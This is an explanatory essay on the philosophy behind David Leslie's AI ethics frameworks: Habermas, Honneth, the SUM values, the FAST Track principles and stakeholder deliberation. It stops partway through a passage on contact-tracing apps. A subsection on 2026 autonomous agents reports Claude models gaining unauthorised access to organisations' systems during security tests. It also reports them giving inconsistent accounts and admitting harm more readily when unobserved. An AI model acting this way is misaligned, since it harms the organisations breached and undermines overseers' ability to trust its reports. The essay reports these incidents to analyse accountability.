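# The philosophical foundations of David Leslie's work on AI governance

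## David Leslie and the philosophical traditions behind his work

David Leslie is a political theorist who works on the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the values, rules and procedures by which a society decides what AI systems may do and who is accountable for them. He wrote the UK government's official guide to responsible AI in the public sector, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), which sets out four "SUM values" of Respect, Connect, Care and Protect. Throughout his work, he holds that AI should respect people's dignity and support their autonomy and their solidarity with one another, and that people affected by a system should have a say in decisions about it. He rejects technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a fixed path and determines social outcomes.

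Before he turned to AI policy, Leslie taught political theory and ethics. SXSW London's *David Leslie*, a speaker profile, lists posts at Harvard in social studies, at Yale in a programme that combines ethics, politics and economics, and at Princeton's centre for the study of human values. He also held fellowships at Boston University and MIT between 2017 and 2019, according to the BMJ Research Forum's *David Leslie*. He wrote the 2019 guide as Ethics Fellow at The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. He is now the Institute's Director of Ethics and Responsible Innovation Research. He is also Professor of Ethics, Technology and Society at Queen Mary University of London, according to the university's *Professor David Leslie*. He sat on the bureau of the Council of Europe's first committee on AI and became specialist adviser to its successor in 2022.

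Leslie wrote the guide for civil servants and technical teams, and he keeps most of the philosophy out of its main text. He is more explicit about his influences in his academic papers, where much of the vocabulary comes from the German social philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Axel Honneth, along with the American pragmatists Charles Sanders Peirce and John Dewey.

### Habermas's discourse ethics

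Habermas died in March 2026 at 96. His public role had lasted almost three quarters of a century, according to Pensky's *Jürgen Habermas* (2026). He belonged to the second generation of the Frankfurt School, whose thinkers wanted social theory to criticise society as well as describe it, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* notes that people can misread the label. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, his mature thought begins with the two volumes of *The Theory of Communicative Action* in 1981. He went on to build his moral theory, discourse ethics, from it.

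Suppose a town council is deciding whether to buy software that scores housing benefit claims and flags likely frauds. An official who wants the purchase could schedule the vote for the holidays, leave the error rate out of the briefing and promise a wavering councillor a new library. Habermas calls this strategic action, because she treats the others' responses as things to predict and steer. She could instead lay out what she knows and try to convince them, accepting that they may say no and that a good objection should change her own mind. Habermas calls this communicative action, in which people coordinate what they do by reaching an understanding. He thinks it is the more basic of the two, since a lie works only on listeners who think the speaker is informing them.

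A person who speaks communicatively makes three claims at once, and a listener can challenge any of them. When the official reports that the software wrongly flags one claim in fifty, she claims truth, and listeners can challenge her with evidence. When she adds that the council may stop a claimant's payments as soon as the software flags them, she claims rightness, and listeners can ask for moral or legal reasons. When she says that the aim is to catch fraud, not to cut staff, she claims sincerity, which her colleagues can test mainly by watching whether her later conduct fits. In ordinary talk, people let these claims pass without comment. If someone contests one, the parties can end the conversation, resort to pressure, or move to what Habermas calls discourse, in which they suspend the decision and argue only about the disputed claim.

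Much of Habermas's theory depends on the idea that reasons can settle questions of rightness about as well as they settle questions of truth. Many philosophers deny this and take moral judgements to express preferences or commands. Habermas accepts it without claiming that moral facts exist out in the world. He thinks a norm is valid only in the sense that everyone concerned would agree to it under good enough conditions of argument, whereas a statement can be true even if nobody could ever justify it.

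Habermas expresses this in two principles. Under the discourse principle, (D), a norm is valid only if all the people it affects could agree to it as participants in a practical discourse. The universalisation principle, (U), supplies the rule of argument that (D) lacks, and Habermas compares its role in moral argument to that of induction in science. Under (U), a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects that general compliance with it would have for each person's interests, and could prefer them to those of the known alternatives.

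Under (U), the councillors consider the rule that payments stop at the flag from each position in turn. A wrongly flagged tenant without savings may lose her home while the investigation runs. Taxpayers lose rather little if the council keeps paying until an official has checked the file. Because the tenant has good reason to reject the rule and an alternative exists, the rule fails, even if the savings exceed the tenants' total losses. This differs from utilitarianism, which ranks options by their sum of welfare. A single person can carry out Kant's test of a moral rule in thought, but Habermas wants an actual exchange, because the tenant may describe her interests in a way that no official would have guessed.

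Habermas defends (U) by appealing to what people already take for granted when they argue in earnest. They suppose that nobody who could contribute has been shut out, that everyone has an equal chance to speak and to question, that speakers mean what they say, and that no force operates except that of the better argument. A councillor who announces that "we convinced ourselves the scheme is fair by keeping the claimants out of the room" undercuts her own claim to have convinced anyone, which Habermas calls a performative contradiction. He thought that (U) follows from these presuppositions, together with a grasp of what it means to justify a norm.

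This is probably the most disputed step in the theory. Critics object that rules for arguing bind people only while they argue, and that a duty to hear the tenant out in the meeting does not by itself create a duty to weigh her interests equally afterwards. Habermas later claimed less for the derivation. No council meeting has ever satisfied the ideal conditions of fair argument, but Habermas treats them as a standard for criticising real meetings. They can serve as that standard even if the derivation of (U) fails.

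The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry treats Habermas's discourse theory of law and democracy as a separate project from his discourse theory of morality, to which (U) belongs. A council's decision to buy software involves questions of fact, local priorities and budgets over which parties may fairly bargain, and it ends in a vote. Habermas accepts majority decisions as legitimate if the procedure was open and the losing side can reopen the argument later. So discourse ethics does not give every claimant a veto over the software, but if the scheme wrongs her morally, it does give her an objection that a majority cannot simply outvote.

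### Honneth's account of recognition

Discourse ethics assumes that people can speak up for themselves. Honneth, who was Habermas's assistant and later took over his chair at Frankfurt, asks how people develop this ability.

His answer starts from G. W. F. Hegel, whom Honneth (1998), in *Recognition*, credits as the only philosopher to have made recognition fundamental to practical philosophy. Thomas Hobbes had pictured life without government as a fight over safety and goods, which Hegel reinterpreted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on recognition, Hegel thought that a person who attacks another's property mainly wants to remind the owner that she too is a person with moral standing, whom he ignored when he took possession. Honneth draws from this the idea that many social conflicts that look like contests of interest are also protests against disrespect.

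Honneth distinguishes three forms of recognition, each of which supports an attitude that people need to have towards themselves. Love and friendship give a person the basic confidence that her needs are worth voicing. Equal legal rights give her self-respect, the sense that her judgement counts as much as anyone's. Social esteem, which he connects with solidarity, lets her see her abilities and way of life as valuable to others. People can develop these attitudes only through the responses of others whose judgement they respect, so the recognition has to be mutual.

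Autonomy therefore depends partly on other people. On a common liberal view, a person is autonomous when nobody interferes with her choices. Honneth would add that she must trust her own needs and judgement enough to choose, and that humiliation or the denial of rights can destroy this trust even when all her options remain open. He calls such damage a moral injury. The flagged tenant may still have a formal right of appeal, but she may never use it if she has learned from years of claiming benefits that officials do not believe people like her.

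Feelings of injury need an independent test, because people can feel disrespected when they lose an unjust privilege and can take pride in a demeaning role for which others praise them. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser proposed one in a book-length exchange with Honneth. She argued that misrecognition is unjust when social institutions prevent people from taking part in social life as peers, whatever its psychological effects. She also held that unfair distribution of resources is a separate wrong, whereas Honneth sees disputes over distribution as struggles for recognition.

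Leslie draws on both Honneth and Fraser. In *Tackling COVID-19 through responsible AI innovation* (2020), he cites them and their joint book when he argues that work on fair AI should begin from injustice as people live it. He writes there of "the moral injuries inflicted by unjust social arrangements" that obstruct citizens' "participatory parity", combining Honneth's concept of moral injury with Fraser's concept of participatory parity. Leslie does not take sides between them, and he may not need to here, since a biased health algorithm can do both kinds of harm. Their disagreement would matter more if a system caused people moral injury without lowering their standing, or the reverse.

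### Bioethics and human rights

In the 2019 guide itself, Leslie names more familiar traditions, writing that the moral vocabulary of AI ethics comes mainly from bioethics and human rights. Bioethics, the study of the ethical impacts of medicine and the applied life sciences, contributes a concern for individuals whose interests a technology affects. Leslie lists its main principles as respect for autonomy, protection from harm, care for the wellbeing of others, and just treatment. These correspond closely to the four that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a book on his reading list. Human rights contribute the idea that all human beings have equal moral status and intrinsic dignity, and that the law must protect their equal freedom, their civil, political and social rights, and their participation in the life of the community.

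In the council's case, the two lead to different questions. Someone trained in bioethics would ask whether the software harms claimants, whether it does enough good to justify the risk, and whether claimants have given informed consent. The last question fits awkwardly because people who need housing benefit can hardly refuse the system that allocates it, whereas patients can usually refuse a treatment. A human rights lawyer would ask whether the council treats claimants equally under the law and whether a wrongly flagged tenant has a remedy. As a public authority, the council owes claimants both, even if the scheme benefits most people.

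In the 2020 paper, Leslie traces human rights and bioethics to a common origin. He argues that human rights arose in response to the genocides of the mid-twentieth century, and that bioethics followed the exposure of experiments such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers had used members of vulnerable groups without their knowledge or consent. He concludes that the principles of AI ethics have a "provisional universalism", meaning that they apply generally but remain open to revision, and that this universalism rests on "a kind of moral grammar that underlies acts of resistance", an idea for which he cites Honneth. The history is somewhat selective. Diplomats drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a US federal commission wrote the Belmont Report, the founding American statement of research ethics. Resistance and public outrage explain the pressure on these bodies better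 than they explain the wording of the documents. Still, the argument gives Leslie a reason to treat the principles as more than one culture's preferences without deriving them from a theory of human nature.

### Where Habermas appears in Leslie's writing

To call Leslie's ethics "discourse-ethical" is an interpretation, and the support for it varies a good deal from text to text.

Habermas has only a small role in *The Arc of the Data Scientific Universe* (2021), Leslie's essay on the norms of science. Leslie cites him for the idea that modern science no longer claims to know an inherent order of things, and counts as rational because it can "solve problems successfully through procedurally suitable dealings with reality". The essay draws mainly on the sociologist Robert Merton, the philosophers of the Vienna Circle, and Peirce.

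Leslie sorts the bibliography of his 2019 guide by theme. The list for the SUM values has more than thirty entries, including the Belmont Report and many policy documents, but nothing by Habermas or Honneth. Two essays by Habermas, "Remarks on discourse ethics" and "Rightness versus truth", appear in the list on "human-centred implementation". The matching chapter covers how a front-line official should explain an algorithm's result to the person it concerns. Leslie writes there that explanation depends on a "shared human capacity to give and ask for reasons", and that "reasons from all affected voices must be heard and considered". He also separates the social meaning of a result, which needs clarifying, from its "normative rightness", which needs justifying. The documented link between Habermas and the guide is therefore in its account of explaining decisions. Habermas may well also have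 influenced the value "Connect", which calls for sincere and open dialogue, but that inference rests on resemblance.

Leslie knew this philosophy before he worked on AI policy. In a 2016 chapter on Alan Turing, he argued that Turing's original account of computation rests on insights into a human social practice, and that the later picture of machine intelligence as successful imitation works against those insights. In the notes, he places Robert Brandom in the same line of thought as Peirce, Karl-Otto Apel and Habermas. Brandom is an American philosopher who analyses language as a practice of giving and asking for reasons. The references include Habermas's *Postmetaphysical Thinking*, which Leslie quotes again in 2020 and 2021.

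The strongest evidence is the appendix to the 2020 paper, where Leslie sets out the moral conditions that, in his view, made modern science succeed. Scientists had to admit they could be wrong, communicate openly, treat one another as rational and responsible agents, and approach inquiry as a social activity. On open communication, he quotes Habermas as saying that nobody who could make a relevant contribution to a disputed claim may be excluded. On standing as a rational and responsible agent, he cites several of Habermas's works on what participants cannot avoid presupposing, including mutual respect, an equal right and opportunity to speak, non-coercion and sincerity. These are, nearly word for word, the conditions of fair argument in discourse ethics. Leslie also proposes a related method, in a footnote that cites Honneth, of finding the norms already at work in a practice and then using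 them to criticise how power distorts it.

The appendix contains neither (D) nor (U). It discusses how scientists test claims to truth, a process that needs to include people with something relevant to contribute. Discourse ethics includes everyone a norm affects. The tenant has a say about suspended payments because they affect her rent, even if she can add nothing on error rates. Leslie does ask for this wider inclusion in the body of the same paper, where he wants "reasons from all affected voices" to count whenever the values at stake in an AI project conflict, but he cites no philosopher there. Read with the appendix, the passage plausibly draws on Habermas. But the appendix also quotes Dewey on the free social inquiry that a democratic public requires, and Dewey could support the same demand without (D) or (U).

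## Dignity, autonomy and solidarity in the SUM values and FAST Track principles

Leslie wrote the 2019 guide for teams that have to decide whether an AI project should go ahead and, if so, how to run it responsibly. The SUM values are so named because he wants them to "support, underwrite, and motivate" responsible work on AI. He intends them for the first decision because they describe what a project might damage or advance in people's lives. The FAST Track principles of Fairness, Accountability, Sustainability and Transparency are more practical and guide the work itself.

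### The four values

Under *Respect*, a team should protect people's ability to make free and informed decisions, to express themselves and be heard, and to develop their talents according to their own life plans. Under *Connect*, it should safeguard honest dialogue and human contact, and take all opinions seriously when designing the system. Under *Care*, it should look after the welfare of everyone whose interests the system affects and minimise the risk of misuse. *Protect* covers equal treatment, social justice and the public interest.

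The Turing Institute expanded the guide into a series of workbooks between 2021 and 2023. One of these, *AI Sustainability in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón et al., 2023), illustrates the values with a psychiatrist who uses software to analyse a patient's speech and suggest follow-up questions. The patient may feel uneasy about the analysis, which threatens her autonomy and dignity. The software may spoil her conversation with the psychiatrist, which concerns the value Connect. It may make harmful errors if its developers trained it on poor data, and may discriminate if the data came from an unrepresentative part of the population.

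Leslie does not formally define dignity where he introduces the values. He writes that all human beings have it intrinsically and equally, then lists under Respect what a team owes them. Judging by that list, dignity is a person's standing to choose how she lives and to be heard by others. The list should not be treated as a test for having dignity. A man with advanced dementia can no longer form a life plan, so under such a test he would have less dignity than his carers, which contradicts the claim that everyone has it equally. It is less clear what respect requires in his case, since most items on the list concern choice.

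Leslie describes autonomy as a capacity that other people help to form. The verbs he uses (ensure, safeguard, secure, support) all describe work done for someone else. Under Connect, he calls the relationship between interacting human beings "developmentally essential" and wants technology to help individuals to be "socialised and recognised by each other", an idea close to Honneth's account of recognition. Leslie and colleagues warn that algorithmic nudging, in which software predicts how people will respond and steers them accordingly, can weaken the conditions people need to exercise judgement and moral reasoning.

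Leslie uses "solidarity" to mean the bonds of trust, empathy and mutual responsibility that people build by dealing with one another, and he thinks every ethically sound social order rests on them. The word often refers instead to sharing risks through taxes and social insurance, but Leslie puts social welfare under Protect. He worries that automation will reduce human contact, and that personalised services will cut people off from worldviews unlike their own.

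Three of the four SUM values correspond to the standard principles of bioethics. Respect corresponds to respect for autonomy, Care to the duties to avoid harm and do good, and Protect to justice. Connect has no counterpart. Solidarity was also rare in AI ethics at the time. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 documents containing AI ethics guidelines and found transparency in 73, dignity in 13 and solidarity in only six.

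If the psychiatric patient consents to the software and it works accurately for every group, a team using the bioethical list would have little left to object to. Yet the psychiatrist may still spend the session reading prompts from a screen while the patient talks. The duty to avoid harm covers this case if the worse conversation leads to worse treatment and harms the patient's health. Connect adds something only if the relationship matters even when the outcome stays the same, and Leslie seems to think it does. WWCSC's *Ethics of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care* (2020), whose lead author was Leslie, groups Respect and Connect as concerns with human agency and social interaction. It reports a fear among parents and practitioners of "reducing human beings to percentages", which more accurate percentages would not relieve.

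One could call these values humanist, since they mostly concern persons and their relations, but Protect fits the label less easily. Under Protect, Leslie asks teams to consider the effects of their technology on future generations and on "the biosphere as a whole". Future generations still fit the label. The biosphere fits if it matters only because people depend on it, and the sustainability workbook does describe a sustainable environment as the foundation for enjoying all rights and freedoms. But on the same page, the discussion of Care also refers to "individual, communal, and biospheric wellbeing", which seems to give the biosphere a wellbeing of its own. Leslie ascribes dignity only to human beings, but he does not clearly limit moral concern to them.

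### The argument from hazards

Leslie could have derived the four values from a moral theory. In the 2020 paper on COVID-19 he argues instead from the harms that AI causes. Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Modern societies are too diverse for any fixed list of ethical values to win everyone's acceptance in advance.
2. People can nevertheless identify real problems that AI technologies cause.
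3. Each of these problems threatens something that people have resisted losing.
4. Values that respond to these problems can therefore serve as a common starting point, open to revision.

Leslie states the first two steps and the conclusion in his main text. The third step is a reconstruction from his footnote on "provisional universalism", where he says human rights and bioethics grew out of resistance to atrocities. Without this step, the argument would show that AI causes problems but would give no reason to address them with values from these two traditions.

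*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) presents the argument as a table that pairs each hazard with a concern and a value.

| Hazard | What it threatens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | Human agency, dignity and individual flourishing | Respect |
| Loss of interpersonal connection and empathy | Solidarity, communication and the integrity of social interaction | Connect |
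| Poor-quality or hazardous outcomes | Individual, communal and biospheric wellbeing | Care |
| Bias, injustice, inequality and discrimination | Justice, equity and the common good | Protect |

The values are provisional only within legal limits. Leslie wants teams to include other points of view and weigh the values afresh in each case, but he insists that every project comply with international human rights agreements and data protection law. For emergencies that force a trade-off, he refers teams to the Siracusa Principles, an international statement of when states may restrict civil and political rights. Any restriction must be a last resort, and it must be lawful, proportionate and open to review. Leslie takes the authority of the underlying treaties and statutes as given rather than justifying these limits with the argument from hazards.

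An obvious objection is that people can call something a hazard only if they already hold the value it threatens. A claimant who dreads going to the benefits office might welcome software that spares her the interview. Anyone who describes the same change as a "loss of interpersonal connection" must already value the contact. If so, the second step of the argument assumes the values that the fourth is supposed to establish.

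The framework's history suggests that Leslie and his colleagues arranged the hazards to fit the values, rather than deriving the values from the hazards. Leslie's 2019 guide listed six kinds of harm, with separate entries for invasions of privacy and for results that nobody can explain. The social care study of early 2020 had three main risks, and the later workbooks have four, one for each value. The four values kept their names throughout. If they had been derived from the hazards, they would probably have changed when the list did. However, Leslie and his colleagues may only have sorted much the same material into different categories.

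Leslie could reply that people often agree that something is wrong without agreeing on which value explains why. A Catholic and a utilitarian can both condemn the Tuskegee study while disagreeing about most of ethics. He makes a related point in the 2020 paper, where he adopts the economist Amartya Sen's idea of starting from injustices that people can remedy. The reply seems right for discrimination and dangerous errors, but it works less well for the loss of human contact, where people disagree about whether anything is wrong.

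He could also say that the judgement comes from the people who suffered and resisted the harm, rather than from the theorist. But many white Americans resisted school desegregation, and they too felt they were losing something. Counting the outcry over Tuskegee as evidence of a value, but not the segregationists' resistance, requires a standard that resistance alone cannot provide.

People who work on the same problem may also see different hazards in it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems used against human trafficking, and found that professional and institutional settings shaped which issues people recognised as ethical problems. Developers treat some features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but these features also occur in consensual sex work. An investigator might worry most about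 the victim the software misses, while a sex worker might worry most about the police attention it brings her.

The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that the hazards are a neutral foundation for the values. Leslie intends the hazards as a way to start a conversation, and the objection is weaker against that use, provided that affected people can add hazards of their own.

### The FAST Track principles and the accountability gap

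Leslie's argument for the FAST Track principles starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's definition of AI as the science of making computers do things that require intelligence when humans do them. When humans do such things, others hold them responsible for the soundness of their judgements and expect them to give good reasons. AI systems take over these tasks but, as "inert and program-based machinery", cannot be held accountable for the results. Leslie calls this an accountability gap and concludes that humans must fill it.

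The conclusion also requires the premise that people keep their claim to an answer when a machine takes over the task. The value of Respect can support this premise. If the tenant in the housing benefit example had a right to reasons from the official who used to decide her case, she does not lose that right when the council uses software instead. Leslie himself warns that an accountability gap may harm the autonomy of the people affected and violate their rights.

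It may be hard to say which person must answer for an AI system's results, because managers, engineers, data suppliers and front-line staff all contribute to them. Leslie divides accountability into answerability and auditability. Answerability requires an unbroken chain of responsible people from the first design decision to the final outcome. They must be able to explain decisions in plain language, with reasons that are sincere, consistent, sound and impartial. Auditability requires the team to keep records of its data, its design choices and the system's behaviour so that others can check them. Leslie prioritises accountability before launch over explanations afterwards because it can prevent harm.

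Leslie calls the minimum standard of fairness "discriminatory non-harm". It applies to the data, the model's design, its effects on people and how staff use it. Sustainability covers long-term social effects and technical safety, meaning that the system is accurate, reliable, secure and robust. Transparency means that the team can explain why a system produced a given result and justify both the result and the process behind it.

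Leslie divides the four FAST Track principles into two kinds. He calls accountability and transparency "governing principles", and treats fairness and sustainability as qualities of a system for which its designers and users have to answer. In Leslie's terms, fairness and sustainability supply the criteria, while accountability and transparency supply the means of holding people to them. A council, for example, can be held accountable for the fairness of its software. Fairness is no less important for being a criterion, because without a standard of fairness nobody could say what was wrong with discriminatory software, even if the council's records showed exactly how it discriminated. The council still needs those records, since otherwise it could only assert that its software was fair.

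In the workbooks, Leslie and colleagues replace the four principles with six, under the acronym SSAFE-D: sustainability, safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship. They present all six as practical goals, each with its own governance procedures.

### Autonomous agents in 2026

The AI agents of 2026 can work on long tasks without supervision, so "inert" no longer describes them well. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic concluded that its models had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence about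 their surroundings in ways that favoured continuing.

Unlike a simple scoring system, these agents can give reasons for what they did, but their reasons fell short of what Leslie requires. When researchers questioned the model from the most serious incident, its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when they told it that no outside observer would see the answers. Another model did acknowledge its biased reasoning. But even an agent with sincere and consistent reasons could not compensate anyone or bear a penalty in the way a person can. The company answered for the agents' actions by notifying the affected parties, publishing its findings and signing an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation group, for a separate investigation.

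Leslie's conclusion that humans must answer for AI systems still holds, but it needs a different premise, which is that agents give unreliable accounts of themselves and cannot make amends, whether or not they are inert. The unbroken chain of responsibility is harder to maintain because no person chose these break-ins and an outside partner had built the tests. The people involved can more easily answer for the conditions in which the agents ran, such as the failure to isolate them from the internet, than for each action. Auditing is also harder. Anthropic missed the fourth incident when it first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, and it later searched about 481 million.

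### Whether principles guide conduct

Many critics doubt that lists of principles change what developers do. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that AI developers have nothing comparable to the conditions that have made bioethical principles influential in medicine. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. They also have a long professional tradition and tested ways of turning principles into practice, and they can lose their licence. Mittelstadt adds that "dignity" and "fairness" are essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can reasonably interpret them in rival ways. These interpretations require different things in practice, so developers who agree on the words may not notice that they disagree about what to build.

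Mittelstadt's point about justification is probably the most serious for Leslie. He holds that consensus on a general principle does not extend to the specific rules people derive from it, so each step from principle to rule needs its own defence. If he is right, the argument from hazards could be sound and still justify Respect only as a starting point. It would not settle whether respect for the tenant requires an official to check her file before the council stops her payments, or only a right of appeal afterwards.

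Part of the criticism applies less to Leslie, because he writes for civil servants. Mittelstadt is mainly concerned with private companies, whose first duties are to their shareholders, and he allows that public institutions may have an implicit commitment to the public interest. However, public bodies often buy their software from private firms. UK data protection law also gives some of Leslie's principles legal force by requiring fairness, transparency and accountability wherever a system processes personal data.

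Leslie presents the SUM values as a "launching point" for conversations about a project's effects, and denies that they are a complete inventory of moral concerns and solutions. In his guide, he asks teams to discuss how to weigh the values when they conflict. He adds a third level to the framework, process-based governance, to put the values and the FAST Track principles into practice. In the version that Leslie and colleagues describe, the team keeps a log of each governance action, the people responsible and the follow-up dates.

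Mittelstadt also thinks of ethics as "a process, not a destination", but he wants binding accountability structures, independent audits and perhaps licences for developers of high-risk systems, whereas a log is not binding in itself. He cites research finding that codes of ethics affect behaviour only when organisations embed them in their culture and actively enforce them. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports little evidence that framework documents have improved the design of AI systems, though it relies on Mittelstadt for this. It also cites surveys in which developers who understood at least some of the ethical stakes described pressure to put performance first.

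A log also does not settle conflicts between values. Under Protect alone, teams should treat all individuals equally and also advance the wellbeing of as many as possible. These aims conflict when software helps most claimants but wrongly penalises a few. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on the ethics of AI agents, objects that principles can conflict without any indication of which takes precedence, and that a focus on them neglects traditions such as utilitarianism and duty ethics. A theory of that kind might rank the principles, but only for people who accept the theory, and Leslie's argument began from the lack of such agreement. He can leave the ranking to deliberation, but then hard cases have no predictable answer.

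Do-Ngoc and Carmel question whether there is a simple gap between principle and practice that better procedures could close. The people they interviewed often had genuine ethical commitments, but their institutions and professions shaped which concerns reached the design and which were narrowed or put off. A log is of little use when nobody on the team has recognised a concern as ethical. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend institutional arrangements that bring affected communities' knowledge into design, and Leslie also looks to those communities for what a project team cannot see by itself.

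## Inclusive deliberation and stakeholder engagement

Leslie gives two arguments, which he rarely separates, for including the people an AI system affects. The first is moral. AI projects force choices between values, such as privacy and public health, and in a diverse society no church, expert or tradition has the authority to make these choices for everyone. A trade-off is therefore legitimate only if everyone it affects can offer and weigh reasons for and against it. The second is epistemic. Affected people know things the project team does not, so a team that listens to them will understand the problem better.

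The strict "only if" in the moral argument is a reconstruction. In the 2020 paper, Leslie writes more loosely that such choices should be made through "equitable deliberation, mutual understanding, and inclusive and knowledgeable communication". *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) gives both arguments one after the other, saying that involving people makes a project legitimate and democratically governed and that it also makes the team's choices more objective.

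In practice, the epistemic and moral arguments can support different decisions about whom to consult. Suppose the council in the housing benefit example has interviewed forty claimants, and the last ten told it nothing new. On the epistemic argument, it can stop, and it might have learned as much from a good existing study. On the moral argument, the forty-first claimant has the same standing as the first to object to a rule that could make her lose her home. But the moral argument is no reason to expect that the council will decide well after hearing her.

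### From Merton's norms to Leslie's

Leslie sets out the epistemic argument most fully in *The Arc of the Data Scientific Universe*. The essay is a comment on an article by the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli, who urged data scientists working on the pandemic to stop feigning neutrality. To explain what norms could support her demand, Leslie turns to the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1942, with Nazi race science in mind, described four norms that bind scientists.

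Merton called the first norm universalism, meaning that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the race or nationality of the person who makes it. Leslie keeps this principle but objects to Merton's criteria. On his reading, Merton took them from the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who held that a statement is meaningful only if logic proves it or observation can test it. Merton therefore defined knowledge as confirmed regularities that serve as predictions. This definition suits physics but leaves out much of what historians and anthropologists know about why people act as they do. Leslie calls it a particularism of discipline, because one group of sciences sets the standard for the rest.

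Leslie also uses Merton's second norm, organised scepticism, to argue that scientists who question every belief should question the privileged position of the physical sciences too.

Merton's third norm, disinterestedness, means that scientists answer to peers who check their work, not that they must be selfless. Leslie objects that Merton never explains where these checks come from. Scientists maintain them by demanding good reasons from one another, and they choose to study what matters to them, as when an epidemiologist counts infections because people are falling ill.

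Merton called the fourth norm communism, meaning that scientific findings belong to the community. Leslie keeps this norm but widens the community. He ends with four norms of his own: situated universalism, methodological pluralism, strong objectivity and unbounded communalism.

Situated universalism is the view that knowledge can aim at general validity even though every inquirer works from a social position and a discipline. Methodological pluralism follows from this view, because a problem such as the unequal toll of COVID-19 needs social and historical explanation as well as statistics. Leslie thinks this applies especially to AI. Systems that stand in for human judgement take over tasks for which people use logic, practical understanding, social sense and moral reasoning, so their designers need all four.

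The idea of strong objectivity comes from the philosopher Sandra Harding. Researchers with similar backgrounds may share an assumption that none of them questions, so their checks on one another will miss it. Harding concludes that inquiry becomes more objective when researchers examine their own standpoint and include marginalised people.

An example from Leslie's 2020 paper fits Harding's account of how experts go wrong. The designers of a commercial tool in US healthcare used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients often had worse access to care and less trust in it, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the tool underrated their needs. Someone who had put off seeing a doctor could have told the designers that spending is a poor measure of illness. However, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the flaw in 2019, found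 it by analysing records. The case therefore supports Harding's account more strongly than it supports the claim that participation is the only remedy.

Leslie draws on Peirce for the idea of unbounded communalism. Peirce held that a true belief is one that would survive inquiry if inquiry went on forever. No scientist lives to see that, so anyone who seeks the truth is working for a community that includes people not yet born. Peirce thought that even simple reasoning about chance depends on such a community. In his example, a person must draw one card from either a pack that is nearly all red or one that is nearly all black. A red card brings eternal happiness and a black one brings eternal misery. Anyone would choose the mostly red pack, but the odds describe what happens over many draws, and she will draw only once. Peirce concluded that her choice is logical only if she cares how such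 choices turn out for everyone who faces them.

Leslie extends this community to the whole biosphere, so that science has a duty to benefit future generations and other living things. Peirce's argument does not support this extension. His community consists of all beings with whom we can have an "immediate or mediate intellectual relation", a description that hardly fits forests. Wanting future inquirers to reach the truth is also different from wanting them to live well. Leslie has a better reason for the extension, since applied science can now destroy much of life on Earth. This moral reason would hold even if Peirce were wrong about logic.

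### Does good data science have to serve the social good?

Leslie ends the essay by arguing that good data science is both sound and socially beneficial, and beyond this that it is good "because it is for the social good". He draws on the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who argued that the injustice of slavery helps to explain its end, because unjust arrangements cannot rely on willing cooperation and so last less well. Leslie applies this to research and calls the moral qualities of data science "conditions of possibility for its practical success".

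The conclusion does not follow from the four norms. A betting company's data scientists could interview problem gamblers at length, hire some of them, question their own assumptions and bring in anthropologists. They could then build an excellent model of when a gambler is about to quit and which offer will keep him betting. Including marginalised people and using several disciplines would improve the team's knowledge, but the team would use that knowledge to harm the people who supplied it.

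Leslie could answer that the company breaches unbounded communalism. It does, but that is a moral fault and doesn't make the work less accurate. Cohen's idea gives him a better reply, since gamblers who learned what the interviews were for would stop giving them. This reply works where researchers depend on willing participants, but less well where companies collect behavioural data without asking, which Leslie himself criticises. So the essay supports a narrower claim, that excluding people and ignoring context often damage data work about society. Leslie also says that nothing guarantees the better outcome.

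He makes a similar argument from history in the appendix to the 2020 paper. As belief in a divinely ordered cosmos weakened, early modern scientists such as Pierre Gassendi and Francis Bacon could no longer settle questions by appealing to that order. They had to persuade one another with experiments and reasons that anyone might later overturn. Leslie infers that science succeeded because its practices were open and egalitarian. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2024) repeats the point for civil servants, commenting that the success of science is "perhaps evidence enough" for encouraging the same kind of communication in AI teams.

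The history is weaker evidence than that. The Royal Society elected no women as fellows until 1945, and science advanced for almost three centuries without them. Scientists needed criticism only from the people they admitted. Leslie deliberately leaves power and social stratification out of his history, which is a reasonable way to find a standard for criticising them but cannot establish what caused the success. His argument is stronger when he worries about talent lost to oppression, and he names Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was a clerk in Madras when he sent his theorems to Cambridge. Even if science did well while excluding most people, it may have done much worse than it could have.

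### Contact tracing as a test case

Leslie's main worked example of conflicting values is the contact-tracing app. In early 2020, China gave people a green, amber or red health code that determined whether they could enter shops or use public transport. People could not find out how the algorithm had chosen their code. Singapore's TraceTogether app exchanged encrypted tokens between nearby phones by Bluetooth. Users who fell ill had to share their token history with health officials, who decrypted it and phoned the people at risk. Many European and American developers wanted to remove officials from the process. Each phone would calculate its owner's risk and send an alert, and no central authority would learn who had met whom.

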